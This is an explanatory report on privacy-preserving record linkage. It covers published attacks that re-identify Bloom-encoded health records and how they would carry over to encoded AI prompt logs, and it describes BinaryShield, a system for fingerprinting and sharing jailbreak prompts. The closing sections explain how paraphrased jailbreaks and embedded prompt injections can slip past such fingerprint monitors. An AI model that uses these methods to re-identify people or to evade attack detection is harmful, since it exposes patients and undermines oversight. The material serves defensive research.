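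A pair counts as a match if its total score passes a threshold. Linkers usually choose the threshold by looking at the data, but encryption rules this out, as Brown, Randall and colleagues point out in *Estimating parameters for probabilistic linkage of privacy-preserved datasets*. The Curtin team looked at a random sample of pairs, seeing only which fields agreed, and judged from experience which patterns of agreement indicated the same person. They chose a threshold of 20, then split up pairs that looked like male and female twins and groups that seemed to record two deaths for one person.

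### How close encoded matching comes to plain text

Schnell and colleagues first matched 1,000 surnames from the German phone book against a copy in which about a fifth of the names had one wrong character. With up to 25 hash functions in a 1,000-bit filter, comparing the encoded names worked about as well as comparing the plain names, and with 50 it was only slightly worse. On two real German administrative databases of about 15,000 people each, the filters again performed much like plain bigrams and clearly beat a phonetic code designed for German names, which produced many false matches.

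Five years later, Randall, Ferrante and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage on large real world datasets*, tested the method on more than 26 million hospital admissions from New South Wales and Western Australia. They found no difference in quality from ordinary linkage, but they had calculated the linkage settings from the known correct matches, which someone doing a real linkage doesn't have.

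The 2022 test removed that advantage by giving its Curtin team no answers or feedback. For 99.3% of the death registrations, the team found exactly the same hospital records as the health department did with plain text. Of the 479 registrations where the results differed, the department found extra records for 432, and 383 of these included correct links. The Curtin team found extra records for 48, of which 42 were correct. Some links failed because one address included the name of a care home and the other gave only the street, or because one record used "Elizabeth" and the other "Liz".

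The Curtin team never compared the records for 291 of the registrations because it had set up the blocking slightly wrong. This error, not the filters, caused most of the missing links, and reviewers discovered it only after the linkage. Randall and colleagues conclude that encoded linkage will always carry a greater risk of processing errors, because a linker who can't read the records has trouble noticing mistakes.

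The choice of threshold can matter even more. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* (Bell, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Datavant's commercial software on the patients of two hospital systems in Los Angeles. The software hashes 18 combinations of personal details, one of which is last name, first initial, sex and birth date. A trained model then scores each possible match from 0 to 100. At Datavant's strictest recommended threshold, 98, recall was 30.6% and precision was about 100%. Lowering the threshold to 95 raised recall to 92.2%, with a precision of 99.4%.

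These recall figures are probably a little high, because Bell and colleagues had no complete list of true matches. They counted only matches found by Datavant or the hospitals' ordinary plain-text system, which leaves out any that both missed. To estimate precision, two reviewers read the plain-text records of 1,173 pairs and searched online directories for the people in them. They couldn't decide whether 58 of the pairs were true matches.

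### One filter per field or one per record

The Western Australian test used a separate filter for each field. This lets the linker weight a surname more heavily than a suburb and skip blank fields. It also lets anyone with the filters count common surnames, so privacy researchers usually recommend putting all of a person's details into one filter. Some countries' laws also allow only one encoded item per person.

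When a whole record is encoded in a single filter, the similarity score doesn't show which fields differ. Rohde and colleagues compare two pairs of records. Paula Smith and Paul Smith are different people who live in the same city and have similar birth dates. Peter Cohen is one person who appears twice, with the same birth date but different cities, because he moved. With one filter per record, both pairs score 0.82, so no threshold can match Peter's records without also matching the Smiths'. With one filter per field, Peter's records match exactly on every field except city, which scores 0.2, while the Smiths' records score 0.8 on first name and 0.7 on birth date.

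In *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys*, Randall, Brown and colleagues (2019) measured the loss in matching accuracy on four Australian health datasets and two synthetic ones. The table gives each method's F-measure at its best threshold. The F-measure combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | First names missing | Plain text | One filter per field | One filter per record |
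|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales emergency | 0.1% | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| South Australia emergency | 2.2% | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| Synthetic, 400,000 records | 2.4% | 0.886 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| South Australia hospital | 3.1% | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Synthetic, 1 million records | 10.0% | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.794 |
| New South Wales hospital | 33.2% | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.829 |

A single filter loses little or no accuracy when the data are fairly complete. It does much worse when a third of the names are missing, because records with only a birth date and a sex look alike. Brown, Borgs and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *Evaluating privacy-preserving record linkage using cryptographic long-term keys and multibit trees*, with a sample of 5 million records, about 30% of them without names. They stopped the linkage after two weeks of computing, by which time the software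 had produced huge numbers of false matches.

On more complete data from Western Australia, the best F-measure with one filter per record was 0.978, compared with 0.99 for plain text or separate filters. The 0.978 result used only name, birth date and sex. Adding suburb and postcode lowered it to 0.781 because people move house. An address also has far more bigrams than a birth date, so it takes up more of the filter even though it identifies a person less reliably over time.

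Randall and colleagues' 2019 tests also suggest that approximate matching matters less than its supporters tend to assume. On the four real datasets, plain-text linkage that accepted only exact agreement within each field scored within 0.003 of linkage that tolerated misspellings. The researchers therefore tried a method without Bloom filters. It makes 14 to 83 keyed hashes per record, each covering a different combination of fields that is enough to identify someone. Two records match if any of these hashes agree, so records with a misspelled surname can still match on a combination that leaves the surname out. The method scored 0.987 on the New South Wales hospital data, but it should do worse on data with many spelling errors or few fields.

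### Why prompts are harder to match than patients

Linkage in the Western Australian data is precise even though true matches are very rare among the 385 billion possible pairs. This is because a name, a birth date and an address are largely separate pieces of evidence, so their scores can be added. With base-2 logarithms, a total of 20 means the observed agreements are about a million times as likely for records of one person as for records of two strangers. The digest test in the earlier example, with ten real cases in a million, multiplied the odds by only 900. An auditor can't add up scores this way for a prompt, because it has no separate fields.

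Matching also seems to be less accurate for longer text. In *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage*, Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge (2025) compared ordinary Bloom filters with a new encoding that computes an embedding for each bigram and then turns these into bits. The embeddings capture which letters tend to occur near each other, not what the text means, so the method would not recognise a reworded prompt. They tested it on North Carolina voter records and on titles of computer science papers, and made the second copy of each dataset by corrupting 20% of the characters in every record.

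For first and last names, at a similarity threshold of 0.8, both encodings had a precision of 0.99. When the records also included the street and city, the new encoding's precision fell to 0.57 and the Bloom filter's to 0.95. On one set of paper titles, the most sentence-like records in these tests, the Bloom filter's precision was 0.64, though it reached 0.98 on two other sets. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the precision of both encodings to at least 0.98 on all of the longer records. Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge appear to have counted a pair as a true match if its plain text passed the same threshold. If so, the scores measure how well an encoding preserves letter similarity and are only weak evidence of whether two records belong together.

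Two patient records either concern the same person or they don't, and someone with enough information can find out. But two prompts asking how to get past a login page may come from a locked-out employee and a thief, and reviewers who read both full conversations might still disagree about whether the prompts are the same kind of request. Without agreed answers, nobody can compute recall or choose a threshold the way these studies did.

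In the linkage studies' test data, records differ because of typing mistakes, nicknames and changes of address, not because patients are trying to avoid being linked. None of the studies tests people who reword a text on purpose to avoid a match, so the studies' accuracy figures are probably an upper limit for prompts, at least where the sender is trying to avoid detection.

### Showing a reviewer a little at a time

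People who link records have long sent doubtful pairs to a human reviewer, a step called clerical review. In the Brazilian project described in *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, eight reviewers read the unencoded records. They accepted a match on a rare name even when other details disagreed, but wanted everything else to agree when the name was common. Reviewers who see encoded records can't tell whether a name is rare unless someone tells them.

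A group at Texas A&M University and its collaborators have studied showing people only part of the data when they match records. Kum (2018), in *An effective privacy enhanced interface to support record linkage decisions*, reports that people who could see only 30% of the data were as accurate as people who saw all of it, at about 84%, and took no longer. With fully masked data, reviewers got 74.5% of pairs right, compared with 84.1% with full access, according to *Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data* (2019).

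That paper describes the group's software, MINDFIRL, which lets reviewers reveal details as they need them, within a privacy budget that a manager sets for each task. The budget's risk measure depends on how much a reviewer has seen and how many people those details could describe. In the version that Rohde and colleagues adapted, a record's risk is the share of its fields disclosed, divided by the number of people who fit them. Disclosing three of seven fields gives a risk of 0.43 if they fit only one person, and 0.043 if they fit ten.

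These systems mask records only on the screen, and the reviewing institution still holds the full text. Rohde and colleagues designed a protocol that gives the reviewer much less. A linkage unit first compares one filter per record and settles the clear cases. For a doubtful pair, it asks the two data owners to encode those records again, with one filter per field and a random key used only for that pair. Because each key covers only two records, nobody can use the field filters to count common surnames across the whole dataset. A model then classifies the pair from its field scores.

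If the model is still unsure, a person reviews the case. The reviewer sees a tick for identical fields and a cross for very different ones, and the data owners send plain text only for the fields in between. For Paula and Paul Smith, the screen would show the extra "a" and which digits of the birth dates differ, with the rest masked. The data owners can also label a name as common or rare, which gives the model some of the information the Brazilian reviewers relied on.

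Rohde and colleagues tested this on North Carolina voter records, using two databases of 50,000 people with some overlap. They left out the easy cases, in which a true pair matched in every field. In one dataset, the average F-measure rose from 0.838 to 0.909 after the model had classified 4,500 pairs and the reviewer 300. The reviewer was a simulation that gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, a rate they took from the earlier studies of masked review. On harder data, in which at least two fields differed, some runs with 200 reviews ended with lower quality than they started with. The reviewer also saw postcodes in plain text for most of the reviewed records, because people in the same state tend to have similar ones.

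Rohde and colleagues' protocol is the closest established practice to what an AI provider might do with a flagged conversation, where a reviewer would see the alert, then a little of the text, and all of it only if necessary. But each step of the protocol requires the data owners to still have the original records, because they have to encode them again or reveal part of them. A provider that had deleted a conversation and kept only one digest of it could not take even the second step.

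Partial disclosure also works better for names than for conversations. One differing letter can distinguish Paul from Paula, but a few sentences about ransomware, shown on their own, could come from a criminal or from the novelist in the earlier example. If the provider's customer keeps the text, it could answer requests for excerpts one at a time, much as the hospitals would. Rohde and colleagues let data owners refuse any request, which protects patients who have not consented. However, a customer might refuse in order to protect an employee under suspicion.

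## Published attacks that re-identify Bloom-encoded records

Encoded matching depends on equal values getting equal codes and similar values getting similar codes. Since 2011, researchers have used these regularities to recover names from Bloom filters without the secret key. Much of this work comes from people who also design encodings, including Rainer Schnell, who proposed Bloom-filter encoding for matching records with two colleagues in 2009 and has co-written several of the attacks.

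### What an attacker starts with

*A Taxonomy of Attacks on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Vidanage, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2022) compares the published attacks by twelve criteria, including what the attacker has to know in advance. Most attacks assume that the attacker has the encoded file and knows some of the settings, but not the key. This is realistic, because anyone with the file can see how long the filters are, and the data owner may well have copied the other settings from a published paper.

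Every attack also needs a plain-text list that resembles the encoded records, such as a phone book or a voter register. Vidanage and colleagues knew of no attack that works from the codes alone. The less the list resembles the records, the harder the attack is. For example, a voter register leaves out the children and tourists that a hospital treats, so some names will be more common in one than in the other.

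The attacker may be the linkage unit, which receives the codes legitimately. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) reports that most research on encoded linkage assumes the parties are curious but not malicious, and that few studies examine how real projects use the techniques. Culnane and colleagues criticise this assumption. They compare protection that relies on it to writing "confidential" on an envelope, which stops only people who wouldn't have opened it anyway.

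Recovering a value does not always identify a person. If a hundred records belong to people called John Smith, an attacker who decodes the name still doesn't know which John Smith each record describes. But a rare surname can identify someone by itself, and so can a combination of ordinary facts. In 2000 Sweeney found that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together uniquely identified over 85% of the US population.

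### Counting common values

When each surname has its own filter, a thief can match filters to surnames by how often they occur, but this works only for the most common surnames. For example, if the thief expects 213 people called Ward and 211 called Cox, a filter that occurs 212 times could stand for either.

Kuzu and colleagues published the first attack on Bloom-encoded records in 2011. It combined the frequency of names with their length and their overlaps with other names. *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (Kroll and Steinmetzer, 2018) describes the test. Kuzu's team took 20,000 records from a voter list and encoded the forenames in 500-bit filters with 15 hash functions. Longer names switch on more bits, and names that share a bigram switch on the same bits for it. Software searched for an assignment of names to filters that fit all three clues,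 and recovered about 400 of 3,500 names, or 11%.

The same team's attack failed a year later. They ran their software on 50,000 North Carolina voters, first with forename and surname in one filter and then with city and ZIP code added, and the problem became too large for it to solve. Far fewer people share all four fields than share a surname, so an attacker has few repeated values to count. Kuzu and colleagues suggested that combining fields might protect against frequency attacks.

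Counting repeated values can also work against keyed hashes. *A Privacy Attack on Multiple Dynamic Match-key based Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* targets the multiple-hash method that Randall and colleagues tested in 2019. The attack works because some of the method's field combinations recur often enough to count. It recovered 14,415 of 8,114,702 records, about 0.2%. Armknecht and Schäfer (2026) write in *Breaking BAD?* that the method was broken within a year of its publication. In this literature, a method can be called broken whether an attack re-identifies 0.2% of the records or nearly all of them.

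### Recognising single letter pairs

Combining fields hides common names but doesn't hide common bigrams, the two-character pieces of names. Each field has only 729 possible bigrams, and each one always sets the same positions in the filter, so three fields allow at most 2,187 patterns. A file of 100,000 people may contain hardly any identical records, yet every record is built from those 2,187 patterns.

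In 2014, Niedermeyer and colleagues used this on 10,000 encoded German surnames. They worked by hand, starting from how often each letter pair occurs in German names, and deciphered the 934 most frequent of the 7,580 different surnames, or 12%. Kroll and Steinmetzer say the method could be extended to nearly all the names.

Kroll and Steinmetzer then automated the work and applied it to the combined filters that had defeated Kuzu's software. They generated 100,000 records using the forenames, surnames and cities of the German population and encoded each record's three fields in one 1,000-bit filter with 20 hash functions. They assumed an attacker who had public lists of common names and places and knew how the hash functions worked, but could not compute them.

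The weakness was a shortcut called double hashing, which many early systems used. The software calculates two numbers for each bigram and derives all 20 positions from them. Each number has 1,000 possible values, so a bigram can produce at most a million patterns, few enough for a computer to check them all. Choosing the 20 positions independently would allow about 10^41 patterns.

The attack tests a candidate pattern using all the filters that contain it. If these filters share a bigram, its positions will be on in every one of them, while the other positions will vary from person to person. Kroll and Steinmetzer found 1,776 likely bigram patterns this way. Frequency alone identified the bigrams for only the first few patterns, so they also used pairs of bigrams that tend to occur together. For example, German surnames often contain "sch", so the patterns for "sc" and "ch" should appear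 in many of the same filters.

Kroll and Steinmetzer's attack recovered 99.7% of the cities, 73.9% of the surnames and 59.6% of the forenames. It recovered all three for 44% of the records. The slowest step took under seven hours on a laptop. The result depended on double hashing and on name lists that closely matched the encoded population, and the researchers described their setting as very special. They still advised against double hashing wherever security matters and suggested choosing the bit positions at random instead.

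### Finding patterns without the shortcut

Between 2017 and 2019, Christen, Vidanage and others developed attacks that look for bit positions that are on together in many filters. If 20 positions are on together far more often than chance would explain, they probably belong to one common bigram. This search, called pattern mining, does not rely on a formula linking the positions, so choosing them at random is not enough to stop it.

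The results vary enormously with the setup. According to Vidanage and colleagues, the 2017 attack correctly identified between 6 and 10 of the 100 most frequent values. Two attacks from 2018 recovered 27,665 and 5,000 of 222,251 records at best, and 41 and 10 at worst. A 2019 attack recovered the most, 36,796 of 222,251 records (17%), but only 163 in its worst case, and it took more than a day to run. Vidanage and colleagues doubt that pattern mining would work on very large databases because it needs so much memory and time.

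Most of the common bigrams in a name file come from common names, so an attacker who recovers them learns most about people with those names. People with unusual names are harder to decode this way, but easier to identify if the decoding succeeds. *Differential Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filters for Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts a code-breaking technique for these attacks. The technique examines how differences between texts appear as differences between their codes.

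### When similarity scores are enough

Another family of attacks ignores the bits and uses only the similarities between records. One of the earliest targets was a scheme from the UK's Office for National Statistics that hashed names under a secret key instead of using Bloom filters. While planning for the period after the 2011 census, the office had decided it couldn't recommend such recent methods because they "have not been fully explored from an accreditation perspective" (quoted in Kroll and Steinmetzer). A name and its misspelling have different keyed hashes, so the scheme added similarity tables, which list pairs of hashes whose original names are similar.

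In 2017 Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, the Melbourne researchers who had advised Australia's statistics bureau, showed that these tables leak names. The similarities between surnames can be drawn as a map, with a dot for each surname and lines between similar ones. "Smith" has many close neighbours, some of which are neighbours of each other, while an unusual name may have one neighbour or none. Hashing the names changes only the labels, so someone who draws the same map from a public list of surnames can match the two and read off the names.

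Vidanage and colleagues report that the attack by Culnane and colleagues identified 93% of 390,523 Australian surnames. The attack worked however strong the hashing key was, because the tables recorded similarities between the original names. In their advice to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, Culnane and colleagues list keyed hashes of several combined fields among the options that can work if the key stays secret. They describe this method as similar to the approach of the UK Office for National Statistics.

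Anyone who has a file of Bloom filters can calculate the similarities without such a table. *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Vidanage, Christen and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to encoded records. The software describes each record by features such as how many similar records it has and how similar they are, then looks for plain-text records with matching features. It ignores records with few or no similar neighbours, because there is too little to compare. The 2022 taxonomy reports a success rate of 55.1% on 25,343 simulated people.

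The 2020 experiments gave the attacker a plain-text copy of the encoded database. With that copy, the attack seemed to threaten every encoding that preserves similarity, the property that makes encodings useful for matching. Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, tested what happens when the two databases only partly overlap. They encoded 4,000 records from the same simulated population and gave the attacker a list of those people plus some others.

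With complete overlap, the attack's most confident guesses were all correct. Accuracy fell sharply as the overlap dropped towards 90%, and below that the attack got nothing right. It also failed when the encoded file was a small part of a larger plain-text list, such as 1,000 patients among 10,000 residents. These tests favoured the attacker, since Heng and colleagues tried about 80 settings, ran each five times and reported the best result, whereas a real attacker wouldn't know which result was best.

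The attack did a little better on neighbourhoods than on random samples, and still recovered some records at 88% overlap. Heng and colleagues suggest that it did better because family members share surnames and addresses, which gives the map more detail. A local clinic's records may therefore be somewhat easier to attack than a random national sample.

Schäfer has published code, titled *Graph Matching Attacks Against Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, for a later version of the attack that was presented at a security conference in 2024. Armknecht and Schäfer report that graph matching also works against two newer encodings, tabulation MinHash and two-step hashing, which other researchers designed to resist attacks on Bloom filters. In 2025 Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge gave an attacker the same data and encoding settings as the data owners, and found that plain Bloom filters protected the records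 least and two-step hashing most.

One design, proposed in 2023 by Armknecht, Heng and Schnell, seemed to resist these attacks. It adds diffusion, an idea from cryptography in which each part of the input affects many parts of the output. The software first makes an ordinary Bloom filter, then computes each bit of the final code as the XOR of up to ten bits of the filter, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. Records that are only moderately alike then look almost unrelated. With the recommended settings, two records with a Dice similarity of 0.5 agree on 50.3% of their bits, against 50% for random codes, so most of the map of similarities disappears.

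Armknecht and Schäfer broke this design by using groups of records instead of pairs. Suppose a town has an Anna Smith, an Anna Jones, a Peter Smith and a Peter Jones. Each name appears twice and the town four times, so XORing the four codes nearly cancels the shared parts and leaves mostly zeros. The same four people's details also cancel in the plain-text list. An attacker can link the members of each such group in both the encoded and plain-text data, then match the two new maps.

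With the recommended settings, the new attack identified 905 of 1,000 records, while an ordinary graph attack identified 2. The best result, with other settings, was 91.6%. Armknecht and Schäfer could not use the standard test databases, which lack enough groups that cancel out, so they built a dataset from 40 forenames, 25 surnames and 2 cities, which guarantees many of them. The attack's performance on an ordinary patient register is hard to predict. It failed when they doubled the number of hash functions to 20.

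Armknecht coauthored both the 2022 and the 2026 papers, which reach different conclusions. The 2022 paper argues that graph attacks should not stop anyone from using Bloom filters, because attackers rarely have a list that overlaps so closely. The 2026 paper says that encodings vulnerable to graph attacks "should no longer be considered secure". The 2022 experiments tested whether a plausible thief would recover names. The 2026 paper uses a stricter test from cryptography. The attacker picks two databases with the same pattern of similarities, receives the codes of one, and has to tell which it is. An encoding fails if the attacker can do noticeably better than chance. The 2022 evidence seems more relevant for a hospital that wants to know what a thief could learn from a stolen file today. But an encoding that fails the stricter test has a weakness that somebody may learn to exploit, as has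 happened several times since 2011.

### What the defences cost

The Australian tests showed that putting all of a person's details into one filter reduces accuracy only slightly unless many names are missing. Using one filter stops a thief from counting whole names, but it doesn't stop attacks on single bigrams. Choosing the bit positions at random defeats Kroll and Steinmetzer's attack and shouldn't affect matching.

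Salting adds another value, such as the year of birth, to the text before hashing. A Smith born in 1950 and a Smith born in 1980 then get unrelated filters, so a thief can count names only within each birth year. *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, a project summary from the German research foundation (DFG), which funded the work, reports that salting significantly reduces an attack's chance of success. But salting loses true matches when the added value is unreliable. If 2% of true pairs disagree on the birth year, the linkage will miss nearly all of those pairs, however well the names match. Rohde and colleagues' random key for each doubtful pair is the extreme form of salting.

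XOR-folding cuts a filter in half and XORs the two halves bit by bit. Rohde and colleagues call it simple but effective. In an ordinary filter, a bigram's positions are on whenever the bigram is present. After folding, each of those positions stays on only if its partner in the other half is off. If the original filter was half full, that happens about half the time. Any other position is on equally often, so the bigram's pattern no longer stands out. If the filter was only 30% full, the bigram's positions are on 70% of the time against 42% for the rest, a difference that an attacker with many filters could notice.

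Folding also nearly doubles small differences. Two half-full filters that differ in 5% of their positions will differ in about 9.5% after folding, while unrelated filters will still differ in about 50%. Good matches remain easy to tell from unrelated filters, but weaker matches become somewhat harder to distinguish, and the comparison uses half as many bits. Folding roughly preserves the order of similarities, so it probably does little against graph attacks.

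Data owners can also flip some bits at random. If they flip 5% of the bits in every filter, two records of the same person that had identical codes will differ in about 9.5% of positions. This stops a thief from counting exact duplicates, but it also forces the linkage unit to accept looser matches. The positions of a common bigram are still on in 95% of the filters that contain it, so someone with thousands of filters can average out the noise. Adding enough noise to hide a whole record would make the records impossible to match, as shown in the differential privacy calculations.

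Heng and colleagues suggest adding invented people to the encoded file to defend against graph attacks. When they added a quarter as many fake records as real ones, the attack's success fell from 100% to zero. An attacker can't tell which codes are fake, and the data owners can ignore any match that involves one. The linkage unit has a quarter more records to compare, and the file must contain enough fake records to bring the overlap below about 90%.

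Armknecht and Schäfer propose a replacement for diffusion called SAUL. It gives each bigram four random rows of bits. To encode a record, it takes the first row of every bigram in the record and turns on each bit that is on in most of those rows. It does the same for the other three rows, then combines the four results with XOR. By their formula, two records with a similarity of 0.95 agree on about 70% of their bits, but two with a similarity of 0.5 agree on only 50.6%, so a thief can identify close matches but learns very little else.

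They measured the loss in matching accuracy on two kinds of artificial data. One test matched 24,613 simulated customer records to a list of 26,625 people. The other matched 100,000 invented records to copies that each contained an error. The table gives the F-measure for each test.

| Encoding | Simulated customers | Errors in every record | Result of graph attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bloom filter | 0.990 | about 1.000 | Succeed when the lists overlap closely |
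| Bloom filter with diffusion, 20 hash functions | 0.964 | 0.970 | Failed |
| SAUL | 0.977 | about 1.000 | Failed |

This drawback is small compared with the effect of missing names on a combined filter, and SAUL took only about 10% longer to compute than diffusion. But the only evidence for its security is that known attacks fail, and Armknecht and Schäfer have no proof and see no obvious way to get one. All the encodings they discuss reveal how similar two close records are. It is an open question whether any encoding can avoid this and still allow records to be matched.

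Carelessness can undo any of these measures. People choose keys they can remember, such as a birth date or a partner's name, and organisations forget to remove former employees from their systems. Germany's cancer registries used a method that, according to the DFG, was more vulnerable to "almost trivial" attacks than earlier publications had suggested.

### Which attacks would carry over to prompts

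Nobody appears to have published an attack on Bloom-encoded prompts, so the rest of this section is inference from the attacks on names.

Counting how often each whole value occurs should work much less well on messages people type themselves. No public list ranks prompts by frequency as a census ranks surnames, and a long message in someone's own words will usually occur only once. Published chat collections could still give a thief a rough idea of which short questions are common.

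Much of the text that reaches a model is copied or added automatically rather than typed. A business that builds a service on a model sends the same system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, with every request. Many users also paste in the same forwarded article or published jailbreak. These texts would produce the most common codes in a log, and someone who recognised a text's code could tell which accounts had sent that text.

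Templates with a blank to fill in may be the most exposed. In the clinic's 400-word template, only the patient's name changes. If the provider encodes runs of 25 characters, a five-letter surname affects 29 runs, and the rest are identical in every request. The filters for patients called Smith would then share a small set of extra positions, so the thief could again count surnames, using the same public list that works for hospital records. The risk is smaller with bigrams, because a 400-word text already contains most of the letter pairs in any ordinary name. For the same reason, an auditor couldn't use a bigram filter to find requests that mention a particular patient.

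Attacks on single bigrams would be easier on prompts in one respect, because the frequencies of letter pairs in English are public and don't depend on a particular group of people. But a 400-word prompt contains around half of all possible pairs, and pairs such as "th" and "he" occur in nearly all prompts, so their bit patterns are almost always on and are hard to tell apart. Kroll and Steinmetzer turned the bigrams they recovered into names by comparing them with lists of names, and there is no comparable list of everything a person might ask. An attack on prompts would probably recover only some of the letter pairs, and it would be hard to tell from them what the person wanted.

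Longer runs reveal more once someone decodes them, because overlapping runs fit together into sentences. But to decode them by frequency, a thief has to know which runs are common. That is feasible for boilerplate and widely copied text, but not for a private letter.

Graph attacks seem the least threatening here. If the 90% threshold that Heng and colleagues found also holds for prompts, the thief would already need nearly all the prompts in plain text. They would learn little new about the contents, but they could learn which account sent each prompt and when. This matters most if the plain text comes from a source that had removed the senders' names, such as an anonymised research dataset. Templates might make the attack easier, because many near-identical requests form dense neighbourhoods like those that helped the attack on families. However, a large log would contain many such neighbourhoods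 that look alike, which might make the attack harder.

AI logs also differ from hospital databases in that anyone with an account can add entries containing any text they like. A user who later obtained the log and recognised their own entries by the time of sending would know the codes for those texts without the key, and could see who else had sent them. None of the published attacks on record linkage assumes such an attacker, so their low success rates don't measure this risk.

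Salting with a different key for each customer would help with most of these problems, because the same text would produce unrelated codes in different accounts. A thief could no longer count how often a text appears across the whole log, or recognise when other customers had sent the same prompts as the thief. The clinic's template would still be exposed within the clinic's own records. The provider could still search for a known attack prompt by encoding it once under each key, which is quick even for a million customers. But it could no longer compare encoded prompts across customers, so it would miss a campaign spread over several accounts unless it already had an example of the text.

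## Matching attack prompts by fingerprint

Giving each customer a separate key protects an encoded log against thieves, but it also hides campaigns that run across several accounts. A similar gap exists between the services of a single company. BinaryShield, Microsoft's design for sharing warnings about prompt attacks, is meant to close it. Gill and colleagues published it in September 2025 and revised it for a conference in 2026.

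A company like Microsoft runs business assistants, consumer chatbots and coding agents, each with its own logs. Internal rules and privacy laws stop one service from passing a user's prompt to another, so an attack that one team discovers today may have gone unnoticed elsewhere for months. Antivirus companies dealt with a similar problem decades ago by exchanging signatures of malicious files. Prompts are harder to share because they may contain personal data and may have been flagged by mistake.

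### How a warning travels

When a service's filter flags a prompt, software called Presidio first replaces the personal details. For example, a request to transfer $5,000 from John Smith's account, with the account number included, keeps its structure but loses the amount, name and number. This protects people whose harmless prompts the filter flags, as long as Presidio recognises the details.

BinaryShield then reduces the embedding of the remaining text to one bit per number and flips some of these bits at random. At the noise setting used for the main results (α = 2), it flips about 12% of the bits, or about 92 out of 768.

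The service sends the noisy fingerprint to the other services, along with details such as the region and the tools the model used. Each recipient searches its own log for fingerprints that differ from this one in fewer than a set number of bits. It reports back only the number of matches, then acts on those matches under its own policy.

In one test, the best cut-off was 276 differing bits out of 768. This is stricter than it sounds because both fingerprints contain noise. Two noisy fingerprints of the same prompt differ in about 161 bits on average. If the true fingerprints differ in 198 bits, the noisy ones differ in about 276, so the cut-off accepts prompts whose true fingerprints differ in up to about a quarter of their bits.

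Each service shares only the fingerprints of flagged prompts, but it has to fingerprint its ordinary traffic too. The search needs only the fingerprints, so a service could in principle delete the prompts after encoding them. Gill and colleagues did not test this.

### Tests on reworded attacks

The researchers started with a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts people wrote to get around a model's restrictions. They used GPT-4o to make altered copies, changing 1 to 20 words in some and completely paraphrasing others. BinaryShield had to match each original with its altered copy and reject an equal number of pairs of unrelated, harmless prompts. The baseline was a version of SimHash designed to spot near-duplicate web pages, which compares wording, not meaning.

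With up to ten words changed, both methods were nearly perfect. At ten words, SimHash missed 40 pairs and wrongly matched 8, while BinaryShield wrongly matched 4. The gap grew with heavier changes. The table gives precision, recall and the F1 score, the same F-measure the linkage studies used.

| Change to the attack prompt | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | BinaryShield | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
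| 20 words | SimHash | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Full paraphrase | BinaryShield | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Full paraphrase | SimHash | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

On a balanced test like this, a program that called every pair a match would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. SimHash's 0.77 on paraphrases is only a little better than that, while BinaryShield's 0.94 is much better. But most of the improvement probably comes from the embedding model. Testing SimHash on the same embeddings would have shown how much BinaryShield's own steps contribute. SimHash might have done about as well, since BinaryShield's step of keeping the sign of each number is close to what SimHash does.

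BinaryShield's precision and recall on paraphrases imply that it matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. Random noise can't explain this, because pairs of random 768-bit rows differ in 384 positions on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so practically none would differ in 276 or fewer. The false matches more likely arise because the embedding model gives all English prompts somewhat similar lists. If so, false matches would recur in any log of ordinary English traffic.

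Gill and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they reported results for, and they acknowledge that these may not suit other attacks or organisations. All the prompts were in English. They checked that the paraphrases still resembled attacks using Microsoft's commercial filter, Prompt Shields, which flagged 80.4% of 500 originals and 78.0% of their paraphrases. The filter missed about a fifth of the attacks, and under this design an attack that no service flags never produces a warning.

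The tests also leave out prompt injection, the form of attack that worries agent developers most. In each test pair, the attack made up the whole prompt. In a prompt injection, the malicious instruction may be one sentence in a long web page or email, so an embedding of the whole input would mostly reflect the surrounding text. Two inputs containing the same instruction might therefore get very different fingerprints.

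### What the noise costs

The researchers repeated the paraphrase test at noise settings from 0.25 to 3. A higher α means less noise.

| α | Average bits flipped, out of 768 | F1 on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 207 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.95 |

At a privacy budget (ε) of 0.25, the fingerprints are nearly random. BinaryShield wrongly matched 821 pairs of harmless prompts, and its F1 score was slightly lower than if it had matched every pair. At a budget of 3, it wrongly matched 36. From about 2.5 upwards, its results are close to those of ordinary embeddings without noise.

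F1 rises until α reaches about 2 and barely improves after that. The settings that work well flip few bits, so they protect privacy less. Gill and colleagues recommend no particular value and leave the choice to each organisation's privacy team.

### Searching 100,000 prompts

In a second experiment, closer to real use, Gill and colleagues mixed the paraphrased attacks into logs of 10,000 to 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then searched each log for the entry closest to each original attack and counted how often that entry was the attack's paraphrase.

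In a log of 100,000 prompts, BinaryShield ranked the right entry first 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings without noise. It kept 93% of their accuracy, and this share hardly changed as the log grew. On WildJailbreak, another collection of jailbreaks, BinaryShield ranked the right entry first 93.8% of the time, compared with 99.3% for ordinary embeddings, and put it in the top five 99.3% of the time. Scores may be lower on the first collection because it contains many similar jailbreaks. If so, some of the wrong answers were other attacks that an investigator might also want to see.

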